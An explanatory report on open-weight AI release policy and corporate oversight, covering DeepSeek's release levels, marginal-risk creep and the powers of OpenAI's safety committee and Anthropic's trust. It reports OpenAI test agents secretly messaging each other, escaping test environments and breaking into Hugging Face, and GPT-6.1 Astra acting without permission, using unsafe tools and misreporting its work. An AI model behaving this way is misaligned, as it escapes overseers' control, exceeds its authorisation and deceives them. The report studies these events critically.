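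### What has changed since 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI could conveniently compare gpt-oss with o3, which was more capable on most of the tests and which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The comparison therefore gave some reassurance about how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms, as well as relative to other models.

Developers can no longer count on this. The best open-weight models of 2025 were weaker than o3 in most respects, but by April 2026 Kimi K2.6 roughly matched GPT-5, o3's successor, in general ability. CBS News reports Moonshot's claim that the later Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, although Moonshot says the model trails the best closed models overall. In biology, RAND's researchers found that the open-weight models they tested were quite comparable to frontier models.

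A developer can truthfully report that its model adds no material risk beyond existing open-weight models even if the model could give a novice dangerous help, as long as one of those existing models could too. Nothing in the Inkling assessment suggests that this is true of Inkling. But Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion compares Inkling with other models, and showing that Inkling is below a fixed level of danger would require a separate finding. OpenAI's researchers recognised this problem in 2025 and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

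The change is also visible in hacking. Every model in OpenAI's study scored zero on the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. In 2026, AISI used what looks like a harder simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the best closed models nearly completed it, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. The two studies used different simulations, so their scores aren't directly comparable. AISI's simulation left out active defenders, whom most real attackers would face.

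AISI did not tune the open-weight models for these tests, and says this may have led it to slightly underestimate them. A developer running a worst-case fine-tuning test on such a model today would start with a much more capable model than OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Fine-tuning might also improve the model more, because a model that can already stay on task for hours has fewer of the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss.

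The fairest comparison would give rival models the same hostile training as the developer's own. Without that, a developer whose altered model outperforms an unaltered rival can't tell whether it has built a more dangerous model or whether the extra training explains the lead. OpenAI's researchers said they didn't have the capacity to do this training for every model in 2025, and the strongest open-weight models have since become larger and more expensive to train. The researchers expected that even small open-weight models could eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that developers would then need new ways to stop people from training models for dangerous tasks, and society would need better defences against models that people trained for those tasks anyway.

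## What do developers' own rules say about publishing weights, and do they bind?

A worst-case fine-tuning test gives a developer a rough idea of how dangerous its model could become. Whether the developer publishes the weights depends on its safety framework and how seriously it takes that framework. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is unusually explicit because it sets conditions for the weights themselves. It is also a change of course, since DeepSeek had stated in an earlier account of how it trains its models that it released all their weights under the permissive MIT licence.

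### How DeepSeek decides

DeepSeek now assesses publication separately from hosting. For a model it hopes to publish, the procedure is roughly this:

1. DeepSeek tests the model without service-layer safeguards in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control.
2. In each area, it compares the model with its rivals and assigns L1 (behind the best open-weight model), L2 (level with that model or ahead of it) or L3 (level with the best closed model or ahead of it).
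3. At L2 or L3, DeepSeek analyses how close the model comes to a red line, meaning a level of risk that the company won't accept.
4. At L2, it must also take strict measures to reduce the risk, and consider publishing in stages.
5. At L3, it keeps the weights private unless the analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety below the red line and the company has recorded this in writing.
6. An internal committee has to approve publication at L2 or L3.

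TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that the levels apply to each area separately. A model with mediocre general scores can therefore reach L3 if it is very good at hacking.

The committee, called the AI Technology Ethics Committee, must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). It is a staff committee rather than a board committee, and its members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary, but no member has to come from outside the company. The members know the model well, and a security engineer may know exactly where testing was limited, but they are also colleagues of the people who built it and the people who will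 sell it.

According to Inc. Russia, if DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin, it can delay publication, substitute another version of the model or limit particular abilities. It can also offer the model through its website and API if the model passes the separate assessment for that channel.

The policy's most important terms leave a lot to judgement. Actualno reports that DeepSeek acknowledges its red lines rest mainly on expert opinion and on an international discussion that is still developing. DeepSeek keeps its record of the safety margin internal, so outsiders won't see how it decided that a margin was sufficient. It is also a little unclear how binding the L3 rule is. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, describes it as a ban on publishing without a sufficient margin, while Actualno's translation suggests only that DeepSeek may withhold the weights.

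DeepSeek also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that a model that could deceive people but has no tendency to do so is a different case from one that does deceive them. This distinction is sensible for a hosted model, but it should count for less when DeepSeek decides whether to publish weights, because fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies much more easily than it can add new abilities.

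### Classifying an invented model

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model called Heron and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area, with higher scores meaning more dangerous. The numbers are invented.

| Area | Heron | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 58 | 74 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 41 | 47 | 60 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 70 | 64 | 69 | L3 |
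| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 52 | L1 |

Heron trails the best closed models in three of four areas, but DeepSeek still can't publish it without showing a safety margin in manipulation. Suppose the red line there is 85 and DeepSeek estimates that fine-tuning could raise Heron's score from 70 to 78. The committee has to decide whether seven points is enough. It also has to approve the L2 result in cyberattacks. If the committee refuses, DeepSeek could offer Heron only as a hosted service, or try to make it less persuasive and test it again, though someone with the weights might later reverse the change.

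Suppose DeepSeek waits six months instead. By then the best open-weight models score 73 in manipulation and 65 in cyberattacks, and the best closed models have moved further ahead. Heron is now at L1 in all four areas, so DeepSeek can publish it after the standard checks without asking the committee, even though neither Heron nor the red line has changed.

In this example Heron was probably below the red line all along, so the result is tolerable. The scheme works less well if a careless competitor has already published a model above the red line. Heron could then be above the line too and still count as L1, because red-line analysis only begins at L2. The standard checks might catch this. L1 also permits publication without requiring it, so DeepSeek could still decide not to publish.

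### Rules at other developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no separate scale for publishing weights. The April 2025 version requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the High threshold. It also lists releasing weights among the changes that can make earlier reports on a model's abilities and safeguards out of date. OpenAI can protect a hosted model at High with monitoring and account bans, but it would struggle to find an adequate substitute for these safeguards in an open-weight model. It could publish gpt-oss because it judged that the model stayed below High even after hostile fine-tuning.

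Under the same version, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model at High or above without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to announce the change, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta won't release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack until it has reduced the risk to a moderate level. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta stops developing it. Because of the word "uniquely", this second rule doesn't cover attacks that people could already carry out with another tool.

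Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Much of that protection is security against theft of the weights. This security would make little sense if Google then published the weights, so the framework seems to rule out publishing a model at these levels, though this is an inference from the security rules rather than an explicit ban.

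Thinking Machines Lab asks two questions instead of setting levels: whether the model is safe, including after someone removes its safeguards, and whether the people who would have to defend against misuse are ready for it. The company then chooses the most open form of release that the evidence supports, which might be a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders. A model that it holds back today could become safe enough to publish as defences improve. The company admits a tension in this, because defenders learn by working with capable models, but wider access also reaches more people who might misuse them.

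Thinking Machines Lab considers a finding that a model adds no dangerous ability beyond that of other models important but not sufficient, whereas DeepSeek treats such a comparison as enough at L1. Thinking Machines Lab's rule is more thoughtful than a table of levels, but it is also looser, and an outsider would find it hard to name a release that clearly broke it.

The framework Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI comes closest to a fixed standard for open weights. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer can publish the weights in full only if the model is in the green zone, which means the risk must remain broadly acceptable after other people have modified the model. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or to selected users, and in the red zone it suspends the release. If Z.ai applied this to Heron, a stronger rival wouldn't be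 enough to move Heron into the green zone. But the document consists of recommendations, so Z.ai isn't obliged to follow them just because it co-wrote them.

### When each release adds only a little

Several of these rules rely partly on marginal risk. DeepSeek compares its models with those already available, OpenAI can lower its requirements if a competitor is careless, and Meta asks what a model would uniquely enable. Considering marginal risk is reasonable for a single decision, although Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

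If marginal risk is the only rule, however, a series of small increases can lead to a level of danger that no single release would have been allowed to reach from the start. Suppose that six developers each publish a model in turn, and that each may do so if its model scores no more than 5 points above the most dangerous one already public, which scores 40 at the start. Suppose also that a model scoring 60 can give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon. If each developer adds the full 5 points, the fourth model reaches 60.

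| Release | Score | Added to the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 47 | 3 | 7 |
| Third | 51 | 4 | 11 |
| Fourth | 55 | 4 | 15 |
| Fifth | 58 | 3 | 18 |
| Sixth | 62 | 4 | 22 |

All six developers followed the rule. The sixth release was no bigger a step than the first, but it crossed the line at 60. A fixed limit just below 60 would have stopped only that release. Small percentage increases also build up. If one release each quarter raises expected harm by 10%, it more than doubles in two years.

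A developer that leads in open weights may be comparing its new model with its own previous one. Each release then raises the baseline for the next, even if competitors release nothing.

#### The defence that an equal model is already public

Suppose a seventh developer also has a model that scores 62. It can argue that withholding the model would deprive honest users of a useful product but barely hinder attackers, who can get the dangerous ability by downloading the sixth developer's model. Transformer put the question in 2025: "If dangerous models are going to exist in the world, why not release another?" It said DeepSeek's apparent lack of testing would strengthen this argument, and expressed concern that American companies would use the argument to cut corners.

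This is a good argument if the two models really are equal, but equal scores don't guarantee that they are equally useful to an attacker. The seventh model might run on cheaper hardware or respond better to fine-tuning. The comparison also has to be with a model people can download, not a hosted one.

The sixth developer has a weaker case, because no equal model is public yet and it can only predict that somebody will publish one soon. If it withholds its model and a competitor publishes an equal one 60 days later, it has delayed the danger by 60 days. That delay has some value, because defenders could use it to fix software or prepare in other ways. But the developer bears the whole commercial cost of waiting, while everyone shares the benefit. Each developer in the sequence can reason this way, so the danger may keep rising even if all of them would rather it stopped.

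### The dispute of July 2026

These questions became a political dispute in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of using distillation to steal American research. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two leading American developers were calling for more scrutiny of open models. Critics, including the administration's adviser David Sacks, objected that this could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep smaller competitors out.

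Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies then signed an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed too. OpenAI's two positions are compatible, since a company can want more testing of open models without wanting the government to ban them.

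The letter argued that open weights give more people access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. It also claimed that they make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Willison was surprised that the letter also defended distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers shouldn't confuse with theft.

Hugging Face was among the supporters. Its staff had just used open-weight models to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents, after Claude's safeguards blocked the work. A company that runs its own model can keep analysing an attack even if another company's filters would block that work. This is an advantage in an emergency, but one case isn't enough to tell whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

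#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with much of the letter. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

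He worries most that authoritarian governments could build the most powerful models, whether or not they publish the weights. His second worry is that people could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights may increase this risk because developers lose control of the copies.

Amodei rejects the letter's assumption that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but would exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He says the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

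This position is reasonable, and more favourable to open weights than Anthropic's critics suggested. But Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails the tests. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, calls the statement ambiguous because Amodei supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry, according to Alexander, expects open-weight models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. If a model that fails can't be published, mandatory testing could eventually keep the strongest open-weight models off the market, even without a ban on the whole category.

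Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from restrictions on free competitors, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones. These interests are a reason to check both companies' claims carefully, but they aren't evidence of which company is right about biology.

Alexander himself would wait. He expects AI to make attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, and thinks governments will react strongly to the first small disaster. A ban at that point couldn't recall the models already published, but it could stop developers from publishing more dangerous ones. His argument therefore depends on the first disaster coming while the models already downloaded are only moderately dangerous. He concedes that AI may improve so quickly, and bioterrorism may be so rare, that nobody attempts an attack in time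 to give a warning.

### What makes a developer keep to its rules

A safety framework is largely a company's promise about its own future conduct, and the company usually keeps the power to change it. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

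Anthropic's removal of the pledge is good evidence that a developer can drop even a central commitment from its framework. However, the pledge concerned developing models rather than publishing their weights, and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. The new position resembles the marginal-risk defence, because a company that pauses alone may achieve little if its competitors carry on.

Developers can also pause without a pledge. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time to improve its safeguards, and that OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic was therefore still cautious after dropping its pledge, but without the pledge outsiders have less to hold the company to if it decides not to pause next time.

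#### Legal and commercial pressure

The law can make a framework partly binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, or face fines. They may still make significant changes if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A developer that finds a rule inconvenient is therefore better off rewriting it openly than ignoring it, which at least lets the public know that the rule has changed.

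Chinese developers have become more cautious under pressure from their government. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce announced plans to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before releasing them, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. DeepSeek's policy followed in December.

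The draft ban probably influenced these decisions, but the companies had other reasons for caution. The security company CrowdStrike, for example, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. If the threat of an export ban explains much of their caution, the companies may become less cautious should the government drop the plan.

DeepSeek has commercial reasons both to publish weights and to withhold them. Free weights helped make the company popular, and if it stops publishing them, some customers may move to Alibaba or Moonshot. But Inc. Russia points out that withholding the strongest models could make business customers more dependent on DeepSeek's own cloud service. The company could therefore withhold a model for commercial reasons and cite safety, or publish it for commercial reasons and record a generous safety margin. Because the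 record is internal, outsiders couldn't easily tell either case from an honest decision.

A rule is easier to enforce if other people can tell when the company has broken it. DeepSeek could let outsiders check by publishing its red lines, the level it gave each model in each area, and the margin it relied on at L3, while leaving out details that would help an attacker. The policy is also too new to have a record. As Exame notes, DeepSeek hasn't announced that it will keep any particular model closed, so nobody knows yet whether the committee would refuse a model the company badly wanted to publish.

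#### Changing the rules after publication

Even a developer that follows its framework strictly can apply it only to its own decisions. Suppose DeepSeek publishes Heron's weights in March, then learns more about manipulation in June and lowers its red line enough that Heron would cross it. DeepSeek can withhold Heron's successor and stop offering Heron on its own service. But the people who downloaded Heron never agreed to the policy, and their copies work as well as before. Tse and colleagues accept in their own framework that if a published model moves into the red zone, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem.

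A temporary lapse in a developer's rules therefore has more lasting consequences when it publishes weights than when it hosts a model. A developer that relaxes its rules in March and regrets it in April can restore them, and it can withdraw a model that it hosts. If it published the weights in March, the restored rules will apply only to later releases.

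## What can outside directors do about a release, and what can they not do?

A safety framework works only if someone in the company can enforce it when the people in charge want to release a model anyway. The chief executive usually decides on releases, but the board of directors can overrule that decision. Outside directors, who are neither executives nor employees, are especially useful because they don't work for the person whose decision they are reviewing. DeepSeek's ethics committee lacks this advantage because its members are staff.

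### A board's powers

A board can delay a release, refuse it, or allow it on conditions, such as a worst-case fine-tuning test by people who didn't build the model. It can hire experts who report to the directors instead of to management. It can also replace a chief executive who won't cooperate.

At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, an expert witness named Schizer said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a board's job, and that a board may dismiss one who isn't advancing the organisation's mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct. His answer was an opinion about a hypothetical case, not evidence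 that Altman did this.

The law gives directors some reason to use their powers. Delaware law requires OpenAI's directors to act with loyalty and care, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI repeats both duties. Delaware's courts treat oversight as part of loyalty. Under *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, directors can be personally liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety.

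Dangerous abilities are arguably as central to an AI developer's business as food safety is to an ice-cream maker's. But courts hold directors liable for breaching this duty only if they acted in bad faith. Directors who set up a sensible reporting system and then approve a model that turns out to be dangerous would probably not be liable. The duty therefore encourages directors to ask for reports more than it encourages them to refuse releases.

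### What directors need

Directors can stop a release only if they hear about it in time. OpenAI's board apparently learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024), which discusses former director Helen Toner's recollections. If this is right, the board could not have delayed the launch, but it could still have told the company to switch ChatGPT off afterwards. If OpenAI had published the weights instead, the board would have found out too late to do either.

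Outside directors also need enough technical skill to question what they hear. OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss depended on the older o3 being below the High threshold, and METR had to press the company on how it set that threshold. A director who didn't know to ask might have been satisfied by a table in which gpt-oss mostly scored lower than o3.

Outside directors usually have other jobs, so they are also short of time. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the hosted model. If a board meets every 30 days, on dates unrelated to the launch, a scheduled meeting has a 37% chance of falling within an eleven-day window. The directors can call an emergency meeting, but someone has to tell them they need one.

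An outside director may still depend on the company in other ways, for example by owning its shares or running one of its customers. Even well-informed, independent directors need the authority to make decisions the company must follow. A committee that can only advise has to persuade the chief executive, and if a committee's powers come from an ordinary board resolution, the board could take them away if the committee uses them too often.

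### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who removed him, testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

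The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make employees stay or investors keep supporting the company. Although neither group had a vote on the board, they could still reverse its decision, because OpenAI couldn't do much without staff or money.

An independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the firing, so it didn't directly test whether directors can stop a dangerous release. Refusing one release also gives employees much less reason to revolt than removing their chief executive does. If the directors can explain what the tests found, many employees may agree with them.

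But the episode does suggest that the power to dismiss a chief executive is a poor substitute for power over releases. A chief executive who has survived one dismissal has less reason to fear another. And if a chief executive publishes a model's weights against the board's wishes, firing him won't make them private again.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI now has a committee of directors with power over releases. But when the company announced the committee on 28 May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of its four directors, and five of the company's technical and policy leaders also sat on it, so managers were helping to advise the board on their own work.

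The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety procedures, and in September 2024 the company made it independent. Altman left the committee, apparently to address concerns about conflicts of interest (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who had joined OpenAI's board that summer, became chair.

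OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes a new arrangement in which the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders would brief the committee on the tests of major models, and it would receive reports on monitoring after release. It had already reviewed the test results for o1, which OpenAI launched the same month as the update. OpenAI (2025) described the same power in February of that year, so the committee could presumably have delayed gpt-oss, which the company published that August.

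#### Its powers since the restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter). The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and appoints its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and obtained commitments in return for not opposing it.

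Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the committee belongs to the Foundation and has a contractual "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The company's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions. KPBS (2025) reports that Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, described the committee's role as "pretty active".

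The power to refuse a model that tests below its thresholds is particularly useful for open weights. Model B in the earlier example was below the threshold when tested but could cross it after fine-tuning. OpenAI's committee could refuse to release such a model, while a committee that could only enforce the thresholds might have to let the company publish it.

It is less clear how the approval right works from day to day. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI hasn't published its contract with the committee or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The committee may have to approve every major release, or it may only have a right to object.

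Whether directors must approve a release or can only object to it matters a good deal if they are badly informed. A late or incomplete report delays a release that needs their approval, but not one that goes ahead unless they object. Relying on objections is tolerable for a hosted model, because OpenAI can still withdraw the model if the committee objects a week late. With published weights, the committee has reliable control only if the release requires its approval in advance.

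#### Who sits on it

The September 2024 announcement named four members: Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired American general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. That would give the committee five members, though OpenAI may have made other changes with less publicity.

The main doubt about the committee's independence is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not on the company's board. As chair, he can attend all of that board's meetings and is entitled to any safety information it receives. If the list of five is right, the other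 three committee members sit on both boards and could outvote him and Christiano.

OpenAI had promised to add a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the deadline as one year after the restructuring, and Christiano's appointment seems to meet it several weeks early. California's version says this director should be a "current" Foundation director, so a strict reader could argue that a newcomer doesn't count, even though a newcomer is likely to be more independent than someone who has just left the company's board.

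Christiano also brings technical skill to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and advised the US government's CAISI on testing frontier models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He is keeping his government post but will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI, so the government loses some of his expertise.

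In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that by joining he neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices. His subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI is about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He asks the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee does poorly by that standard because outsiders can verify very little of what it does.

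#### What it has done

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, finds this encouraging but notes the lack of detail about when and why the committee acted. It is unclear whether either formal request was for the postponement of gpt-oss that Altman announced in July 2025.

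The group is more worried about staffing. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". But under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The Foundation's directors can therefore probably fix any staff shortage themselves.

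Staff might have helped the committee in the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack. The group doesn't know whether anyone told the committee any of this.

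The power to stop releases wouldn't have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the models. But the committee's authority also covers how the company develops models. If the directors had heard about the messages in May and understood them, they could have demanded that OpenAI stop the tests until it had secured the test environments. They would have needed someone to read incident reports every week and know which ones to pass on.

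#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because, in tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. The model had improved in other respects, and Jain said OpenAI had to balance persistence on difficult tasks against the risk of unauthorised actions.

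It isn't known whether the committee had any part in this decision. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* refers only to the safety team. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains why the company delayed and then cleared the earlier GPT-6 Astra, doesn't mention the board or the committee either. The directors may have asked for the delays, approved them or only received a report.

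If managers shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on their own, that reflects well on them, but the case is weak evidence of what would happen if they wanted to release a model and the directors didn't. The committee would provide better evidence of its independence by publishing a short record of each decision, with the date, the model, the form of release and the result. The record wouldn't have to include anything useful to an attacker.

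The record should include the form of release, as the clearance of GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI judged that the model had reached its Critical threshold for hacking, and released it with classifiers and monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity, and limited its strongest cyber abilities to vetted users. If the committee approved the release because of those protections, its approval wouldn't extend to publishing the weights.

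### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gives outsiders power over its board through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust should have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

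The founders' 50.1% doesn't give them control of the board. If they choose three directors and the trust chooses four, the trust's appointees can outvote theirs. The founders' majority has more effect on the other shareholders, who can't win an ordinary vote even if they all vote together. Those investors therefore can't elect their own directors, whether they want faster releases or more caution.

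But the trustees' power to choose directors does not let them stop a release directly. Suppose the trustees learn that Anthropic is about to launch a model they consider dangerous. They can ask their four directors to stop the launch. If those directors disagree, the trustees can replace them, and the new majority can then instruct the chief executive or dismiss him. Finding four suitable replacements could easily take longer than the time left before launch.

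Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule giving the board the final say over releases. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of Anthropic's trustees, and noted that the founders helped select the first ones. On paper, OpenAI's committee has more power over any particular release because it can halt it directly. Anthropic's trust has a different advantage, which is that its trustees should have no financial stake in the company's success.

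Acting through the board is slow, but that matters less at Anthropic than it would at an open-weight developer. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so a new board majority could still withdraw a model weeks after its launch.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also try to force changes that directors didn't make. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. No court has tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

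Much of the suit concerns oversight. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. His office also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing.

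These claims are about how OpenAI supervised its tests, and the press reports don't mention the committee. But the Foundation is a defendant, and the committee's job is to oversee safety, so the case could reveal what the directors knew and when. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his earlier inquiries by answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responds that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He says OpenAI has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards, and that it will continue to work with the attorney general.

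Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. He also wants it to require monitoring and secure test environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but the orders about monitoring and testing would probably matter more. OpenAI could carry out those orders on its own computers, but not on the copies of gpt-oss that other people run.

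### Before, on and after the day of publication

Outside directors act through the company, by instructing its managers, spending its money and approving its contracts. Any power they have to stop a release ends when the company publishes the weights, because it can't stop people who have the weights from using the model. A court that gives orders to OpenAI faces the same limit.

#### Before publication

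Until the weights are published, directors can use all their powers, and they should vote on publication separately from hosting. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a model has a serious flaw that the company's tests missed, and that another month of testing would find half of such flaws. If the company hosts the model now and discovers a flaw on day 30, the board can have it withdrawn. If the company publishes the weights now, there is a 4% chance that a seriously flawed model stays in circulation indefinitely. Waiting a month cuts that chance to 2%. A board could reasonably approve hosting and refuse publication on the same evidence.

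The directors can use the extra month to get answers that management may not have volunteered. They can ask how dangerous the model became under hostile fine-tuning, and also what budget the testers had and which tests they left out. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. The committee could also ask to hear from these assessors without managers in the room.

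#### On the day

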